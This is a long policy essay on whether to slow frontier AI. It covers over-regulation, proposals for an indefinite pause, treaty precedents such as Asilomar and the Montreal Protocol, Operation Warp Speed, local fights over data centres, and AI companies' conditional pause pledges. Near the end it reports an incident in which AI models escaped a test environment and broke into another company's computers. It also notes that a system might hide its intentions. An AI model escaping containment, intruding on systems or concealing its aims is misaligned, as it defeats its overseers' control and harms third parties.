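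The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade. Their estimate assumes the rice was ready, but the first version contained little beta-carotene. Scientists produced a much richer version in 2005, but breeders then struggled to match the yields of local varieties. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these technical problems explained the delay more than activists did. Regulation may still have slowed this work, because breeders needed permits for field trials.

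Other evidence suggests that governments have been too wary of genetically modified crops in general. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, but a 2016 National Academies review found no evidence that foods made from them were riskier than other foods.

### What the review of false alarms can show

Critics of regulation chose most of these examples, just as the European Environment Agency chose most of its cases because they were missed hazards. Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four: saccharin, food irradiation, a blight of American maize, and the swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Some of the other alarms had never led to regulation. Lists of past false alarms are therefore doubtful until someone has checked each case.

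But the review cannot show that over-regulation is rare. It leaves out excessive rules against real dangers, so it would not count even absurdly strict rules on reactors or drugs. It also starts from complaints, and few people complain about a medicine that a company abandoned because trials would cost too much. To learn how often governments regulate too much, researchers would have to weigh the costs and benefits of a random sample of rules, including rules nobody has criticised.

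### Could a pause on AI become permanent?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance at 10% to 50% that legal limits with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He describes three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could keep extending a pause that they had meant to be short. Germany's moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months and became part of the phase-out.
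- They could set requirements so strict that they amount to a ban. Barnett compares this to American nuclear power, where building a plant remained legal but capacity has been nearly flat since 1990.

He expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening as the overhang of computing power grew. But extension is not certain. In one of his own examples, scientists resumed work on recombinant DNA after the moratorium of the 1970s, once biologists had agreed on safety rules they could follow. A pause on AI might end only if developers had an equally practical test to pass.

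Barnett also argues that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more and more people could afford to train a dangerous system. If a ban on advanced chips made computing eleven times as expensive, but its price kept halving every two and a half years, the price would be back to its original level in less than nine years. Any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich.

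*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that stopping a technology requires a dystopia. Someone in 1978 who learned that no nuclear plant started in the United States from then on would open until 2023 might have predicted a war or a dictatorship. Instead, ordinary regulators made the plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. Opposition has similarly stopped most research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, without a police state.

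The reply to Barnett's point about cheaper computing is that innovation depends on a few places with skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit. If regulation drives money and talent out of AI, algorithms will improve much more slowly. A handful of companies also control key stages of chip production, which makes the hardware easier to regulate.

The reply is convincing about the police state, at least for a pause of a few decades. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of the precedents cover only about 50 years and that AI is easier to copy and to develop remotely than most technologies. Another of its arguments has weakened since 2023, when it could say that politicians had no way to distinguish AI's economic promises from ordinary hype. That was much harder to say by 2026, because AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' software.

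However, if ordinary institutions can stop a technology for decades, over-regulation is easier and Barnett's main worry is more plausible. A society can also avoid dystopia and still lose a great deal, as the deaths from coal smoke in Germany suggest. How much it would lose from a long pause on AI depends on the same uncertain quantities that determine the results of the formal models of delay.

### How one error leads to the other

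In 2008, staff at the company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but the company put off building defences. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later called the nuclear disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. After the disaster, Japan kept dozens of undamaged reactors idle, and people died in cold homes. Better defences at one plant might have prevented both the disaster and the overreaction.

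A disaster that a modest rule would have prevented could do more to bring about a permanent ban on AI than the rule itself, so people who fear such a ban have a reason to support some early safeguards. But early rules can also grow through the regulatory ratchet, which is a reason to choose them carefully rather than support every proposal.

Too much regulation can also provoke a reaction that leaves too little. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. Further orders in 2025 and 2026 moved significant licensing powers to the Department of Energy. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* objects that Congress created the commission in 1975 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It concedes that environmental reviews have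 been too slow, but warns of a "deregulatory ratchet", in which officials remove one independent review after another because each still causes some delay.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) add that nobody has a well-tested replacement for the current radiation standards. They fear that an accident under looser rules could cause irreversible public distrust of nuclear power.

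Faster licensing may not make reactors much cheaper either, because much of the cost came from design changes and poor management during construction. From the 1990s, a reform meant to prevent such changes let a company get a single licence to build and run a plant if it submitted a complete design first. But when builders in Georgia and South Carolina found parts that were difficult or impossible to install, they needed several extra layers of approval to change the design. The South Carolina project collapsed after spending $9 billion.

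## When restraint has been agreed, and when it has failed

The rules on petrol, medicines and reactors mostly applied to companies within one country, but a limit on frontier AI would have to bind rivals in several. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has looked for exceptions to the common assumption that nobody has ever managed this with a valuable technology. His catalogue of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study.

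His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes delays that nobody intended. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The essay also describes deliberate refusals. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller never got to build a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

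Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because such cases are easy to overlook. The hydrogen bomb is well known because it was built, while Teller's larger design is little known. When historians do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could have.

That may be true, but the catalogue cannot show how often it happens either, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Some entries are also weak examples of restraint. In Project West Ford, the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, then lost interest largely because communications satellites worked better. And when one country gives up a technology, others may develop it almost as fast.

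AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has studied fewer cases in more depth. It looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and "challenge trials", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, and that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. But it is unclear who could have captured that value, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation.

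To learn what makes restraint last, we can ask the same questions of each case: who could build the technology, what people gave up, whether others could detect cheating, what substitutes existed, and whether the limit could change later.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into bacteria that would copy it, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford shelved a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would use DNA from animal viruses.

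The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more tightly sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria, so that any bacteria that escaped would die. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them.

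Cheating was hard to hide in such a small field. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and the journal *Science* reported the breach within months.

Meanwhile, biologists tested the danger and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982.

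So the regulatory ratchet is not inevitable. The experiments gave officials a publicly defensible reason to loosen the rules, and no accident had made them afraid to do so. They kept a framework for the riskier work, and NIH did not propose replacing it until August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research.

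However, the people who agreed to the restraints at Asilomar lost only some months and some convenience, at a time when nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, while researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

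Only a few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. It resumed the search in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The treaty then gave DuPont a market for the more expensive replacements.

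Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and after a few years they could not sell to them either. As more countries joined, those outside lost more suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Governments could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds majority could change the schedule for gases the treaty already covered, and the change bound everyone. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a global halt to advanced AI, cites the switch from CFCs to safer gases called HFCs as a precedent. But HFCs turned out to be powerful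 greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut them too.

Scientists can detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

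The treaty was also an unusually good bargain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the same cuts would have brought it about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, which makes this an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

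### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It was the first treaty among many countries to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. But as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, it has no formal means of verifying that members comply.

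The United States gave up little by joining. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones and did not want to encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon. The Soviet Union also joined, but at about the same time it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme, on diseases such as smallpox, plague and anthrax.

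In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992.

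Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If he was right, the lack of inspections both hid Soviet cheating from the Americans and left Soviet officials with no good evidence that the Americans had stopped.

Governments later negotiated a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats. The objection had some merit, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

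The treaty still did some good. Most countries have no biological weapons programme, and those that break the ban have to do so in secret, which makes the work slower and less effective. But even if most countries obey a ban, it gives limited protection when one country can create the danger alone.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. A group of American advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Any such plant run by a national government would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what the government intended.

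Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for cheating, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

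The plan would probably have failed anyway, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. But its terms gave him good reasons to refuse, since the United States would have kept both its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them while the authority was being set up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. China could make the same objection to Amodei's plan, which would let American companies slow down only while they stay ahead.

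The more encouraging lesson is that a powerful government officially proposed something so radical. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* explains that the proposal followed a catastrophic war and that people had seen what the bomb did to cities. Governments may have to decide about other technologies without such a vivid warning.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

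In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins' own children could inherit the changes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. About 30 European states have accepted a treaty that forbids heritable changes, but most other countries reached the same position separately, so Grace is nearly right to list human genetic modification, like cloning, as something countries avoid without explicit coordination. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none expressly allowed them.

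Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, so the ban has deprived few people of a healthy child. It came under more strain in 2025, when an American start-up raised $30 million to study embryo editing. That same year, several gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning by 38 scientists, published in December 2024, that such organisms could endanger living things. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that antibodies might not work against mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other microbes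 that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognise them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop them.

No group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that building one might become possible in ten to 30 years. In July 2026 the US government issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for several kinds of biological research, including mirror life. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had banned mirror life by law as of September.

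Scientists disagree about which mirror-biology research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates their risks as low. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins could be a key step towards a living mirror cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in which one adviser argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework. A narrow ban would hinder medicine less but would allow research that comes closer to creating a mirror organism.

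### How AI compares

| | Who could build it | What people gave up | Could others see cheating? | Substitute | Could the limit change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of biologists | Months of research | Usually | Safer experiments with weakened bacteria | Yes, it loosened |
| CFCs | A few chemical companies | Cheap refrigerants and spray gases | Yes, from air samples | New gases | Yes, it tightened |
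| Biological weapons | Any country able to make vaccines | A weapon of doubtful use | No | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Hardly |
| Atomic energy (no agreement) | One country, with another close behind | The most powerful weapon ever made | Only with inspectors | None | Not applicable |
| Edited babies | Skilled fertility laboratories | A few healthy births | Sometimes, after a birth | Embryo screening | Yes, in each country |
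| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Perhaps some research tools | Unclear | Mirror molecules | Yes |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, using chips from a few suppliers | Very large profits and benefits | Partly | Existing and specialised AI | Only if developers can show that a system is safe |

AI most resembles the CFC case in its small number of chip suppliers. Governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips could limit who trains the largest models. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, whereas the equipment needed to make CFCs never fell at that rate. If the trend continued, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten years.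 The proposed agreement therefore also limits research into better algorithms, though such limits are much harder to enforce than limits on factories.

Cheating on an AI agreement would be easier to hide than cheating on limits on CFCs. AI Impacts notes that a reactor under construction is unmistakable, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because the same equipment can be used for both lawful and forbidden work.

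Software is also easy to copy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it, because knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread. Yet chemists still know how to make CFCs, and physicists know how an atomic bomb works. Limits on those technologies depend on the factories and materials needed to make them. Training an AI model also requires factories and materials, but the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy and run on far fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that avoiding training dangerous models would be much cheaper than containing them afterwards, when governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

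Being able to change the limit matters as much for AI as it did for recombinant DNA, but past treaties offer little help with this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the terms of major arms and environmental agreements and found none that named a condition for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with what happens when one country wants to leave. AI researchers also have no safety test as convincing as the mouse experiments that helped relax the Asilomar rules.

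### Did the successes give up anything valuable?

A sceptic can accept this history and reply that countries kept their promises when they had little to lose by doing so. DuPont had other products, nuclear powers did not need anthrax, and nobody sells mirror bacteria. When the atomic bomb was at stake, negotiations failed. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a global halt, concedes that the comparable cases often involved modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful to companies and armies well before progress has to stop.

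*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also favours a ban. It replies that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and adds that a ban could leave existing chatbots and specialised medical AI alone. The reply will persuade only people who are already fairly sure that the superintelligence would be fatal.

Restraint can cost much less than people expect. Before 1987 the CFC industry warned that American equipment worth more than $100 billion depended on its gases. Replacing the gases proved fairly cheap, largely because the threat of regulation made companies develop substitutes. Restrictions on general-purpose AI might similarly shift investment towards narrower systems that do much of the same work. But nobody knows how much they could do, and an army that wants the most capable system available will not accept a narrower one.

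The sceptic is still right about the general pattern. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a technology's payoff was distant and uncertain and it had no profitable uses in the meantime, while AI companies make money from each new model. That makes it hard to stop AI in general. It may be easier to agree on a limit for something that no company sells yet, such as the full recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow, because existing products could stay on the market. But unlike mirror bacteria, automated research is something that companies hope will make them rich.

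## When speed has been agreed, and what gets in its way

The prospect of profit does not always make a technology arrive quickly. In 2021 the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and others estimated that having enough factories to vaccinate three billion people a year against covid was worth about $5,800 for each person vaccinated, while companies were charging $6 to $40. A company that spent heavily to finish a few months earlier would have paid the full cost of hurrying and received a tiny part of the benefit, so if societies wanted vaccines sooner, someone else had to pay for the speed.

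### Operation Warp Speed

The US government paid for the development of Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments that began in May 2020. It aimed to produce 300 million doses by January 2021. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a summary by Congress's auditors. The fastest until then, the mumps vaccine, took about four years in the 1960s.

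Companies normally spend much of that time avoiding wasted money. They finish one stage of testing, study the results, decide whether to pay for the next, and build a factory only once they are fairly sure the vaccine works. In 2020 they did many of these things at once. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March and began its final trial, with 30,000 people, in July.

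Companies also started large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. FDAnews reported that Army engineers supervised factory expansion and that officials gave priority to 18 of the companies' supply contracts. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation. In August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number. The whole programme cost about $18 billion, or $55 per American.

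Officials backed six vaccines, which used several technologies. If each had a 40% chance of working, and the chances were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one worked. Vaccines of the same type tend to fail for the same reasons, so the variety mattered as well as the number.

The Food and Drug Administration still required large randomised trials. It said in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, which ruled out a decision before the presidential election. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine, which meant the vaccine was about 95% effective. The agency authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The authorisations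 were temporary, GAO notes, and the trials continued while the companies sought full licences.

Production fell well short of the goal. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 (Craven, 2021, *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal*). One factory waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. Problems at another factory, in Baltimore, led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses.

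### Why governments seldom repeat it

Everyone involved in Warp Speed agreed on what counted as success, and a trial could show whether they had achieved it. The pandemic threatened politicians, executives and voters. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, which could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the virus. With a tenth as many infections, Pfizer would have needed far longer to count 170 cases. Scientists had already spent decades on the technology behind both vaccines, so the programme sped up only the last stage of the work.

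Few other goals have all these advantages, and officials who spend public money on several projects must expect some to fail. Two of Warp Speed's six vaccines never received American authorisation, but hardly anyone minded during a pandemic. In 2011, by contrast, the bankruptcy of Solyndra, a solar company with a federal loan guarantee of $535 million, led to months of hostile hearings. Support also fades as the threat recedes. The government dissolved Warp Speed's successor on the last day of 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts (2022), and in August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, a technology Warp Speed had funded.

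The Apollo programme had an equally clear goal. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the decade ended. Astronauts landed in July 1969, after the government had spent more than $20 billion. A fire in 1967 killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for 20 months, but NASA met the deadline. The shared threat was the Soviet lead in space. Once Americans had won the race, Congress would not pay for anything as ambitious.

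### National programmes to speed up AI

Governments that want faster AI have mostly tried to get more computing power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. In September 2026, at the meeting where AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, he said the companies would make communities "happy" about the construction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

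In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 it planned seven of them, at a cost of about €30 billion. China has concentrated on making its own chips, because American export controls have kept it from buying the best foreign ones since 2022. A state fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest in the chip industry.

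Unlike Warp Speed, these programmes have no set end point, and each is partly an attempt to keep up with the others. Private investors also carry most of the financial risk. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency, forecasts a further 75% increase in 2026. The 2025 figure alone exceeds the cost of Apollo, even after adjusting for inflation. The public carries some of the risk too, because people who live near a data centre may pay higher electricity bills and everyone is exposed to whatever effects the models have.

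### Grids, equipment and permits

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency, in its November 2026 outlook, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% of 2025, so the agency expects the build-out to continue at roughly its present speed. In April it said that shortages had made even faster growth less likely.

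Grids are the tightest constraint. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites an outlook that counts 93 large AI sites, which would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. Jiemian News reported that in some of the fastest-growing markets, the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times. Not all of them will open. The IET counts 140 proposed sites in Britain alone that would also need 50 gigawatts, which suggests that many of these proposals are speculative.

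Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the bottlenecks, including transformers and new transmission lines, on a scale that runs to six years.

Some of the delay comes from how grid operators manage their queues. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a connection, including wind farms, solar farms and data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect fairly soon. For example, a data centre might connect earlier if it agreed to use less power when the grid is strained.

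Federal support cannot remove most local obstacles, because American towns and counties decide what people may build on private land. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) tracks projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a third-quarter count from another tracker, Relae, which includes only cancellations.

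| 2026 | What the tracker counted | US projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae counted 16 cancellations in the last row's quarter, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects by refusing permission or banning data centres through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The row does not show that opposition is weakening, because a cancelled project will not go ahead, at least on that site, while a delayed one still may.

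The opposition is also organised. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Data Center Watch says Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

### What the neighbours object to

Many of the objections to data centres are reasonable. Trump, however, has said that communities should oppose them only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

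Electricity bills are a common obstacle. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours from spare capacity, the charge falls to 8.3 cents for everyone. If the grid has to spend an extra $400 million a year on power stations and lines to supply the data centre, and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. The International Energy Agency accepts that both can happen. In the eastern United States, where supply is tight, the independent monitor of the PJM grid attributed $9.3 billion of one year's charges to demand from data centres.

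Data centres use a small share of most countries' water, but a single large site can be one of the biggest users in its area, which matters most in dry places. Residents also complain about the constant noise of cooling fans and generators, and about pollution from gas turbines that developers install when they cannot get a grid connection.

Others object that they weren't consulted. Developers often negotiate in secret, and local officials sign agreements not to reveal which company is behind a project. In Tucson, Arizona, residents learned from leaked or released documents that a proposed data centre was meant for Amazon. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step that would have given it access to city water. This complaint is harder to answer with money, because people want a say in what happens to their town even when the project would make them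 richer.

### Why these obstacles make a poor speed limit

Obstacles to building data centers probably slow frontier AI a little, since training the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so some people who want a slower pace may welcome them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times cites, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

But a zoning board decides whether a building is too loud or uses too much water, and it cannot judge what the computers inside will do. It may refuse a data centre that would have served hospitals and approve one that trains a dangerous model. A shortage of computing could also slow the adoption of AI more than its development, because a company in a race may turn customers away rather than interrupt its research.

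Electricity use is also a rough measure of capability. The International Energy Agency finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, though people keep inventing tasks that need far more. A company that cannot get more power can still build better models by improving its software and replacing old chips.

Developers who are refused in one place can also build in another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and did not resume until 2022. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that people there were protesting about water by February. After Tucson's refusal, the developer kept the same site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. This helped residents but did nothing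 to slow AI. When projects move to a country with weaker safeguards, the local refusal may even make AI more dangerous. It could also shorten the American lead over China, which Amodei wants companies to use for work on safety.

These obstacles also don't depend on evidence about danger. The adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend would rise as a technology proved safe, whereas a grid queue gets shorter when someone builds a power line, whether or not the models have become safer. The International Energy Agency thinks investment to remove the bottlenecks could push demand above its central projection after 2030, so an accidental slowdown now could be followed by a sudden acceleration.

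Developers can meet many of the objections without slowing down. In the grid example, a special tariff could charge the data centre the full $400 million, so its neighbours would pay no more than before. The developer could also recycle its water and install quieter fans. Many residents might then drop their opposition, and the company could train the same model it had planned.

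## What AI companies have done to slow themselves

Since 2023, AI companies have made several promises to slow down or stop, usually after someone else had asked them to. Power shortages and zoning boards also slow them down, but by accident.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, who started his own AI company, xAI, the same year, was among the more than 30,000 people who signed it, but no leading company paused.

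### Promises to stop under stated conditions

The companies preferred conditional promises. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. That December OpenAI began grading its models' dangerous abilities from low to critical, and said it would stop developing any model that stayed critical despite its safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit that each company would choose for itself.

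A conditional promise has an advantage over a six-month pause, which would have ended on schedule whether or not anything had become safer. But the company that makes the promise also sets the limit, judges whether its model has passed it, and can rewrite the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and said it would instead delay it if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

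Both companies had made their restraint depend partly on what their rivals did, as the race models predict. This makes the promises more believable but less useful, because in a close race each company can cite a rival as its reason to continue.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei later gave this attack as a main reason to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause. OpenAI did not confirm this. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

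### What the employees asked for

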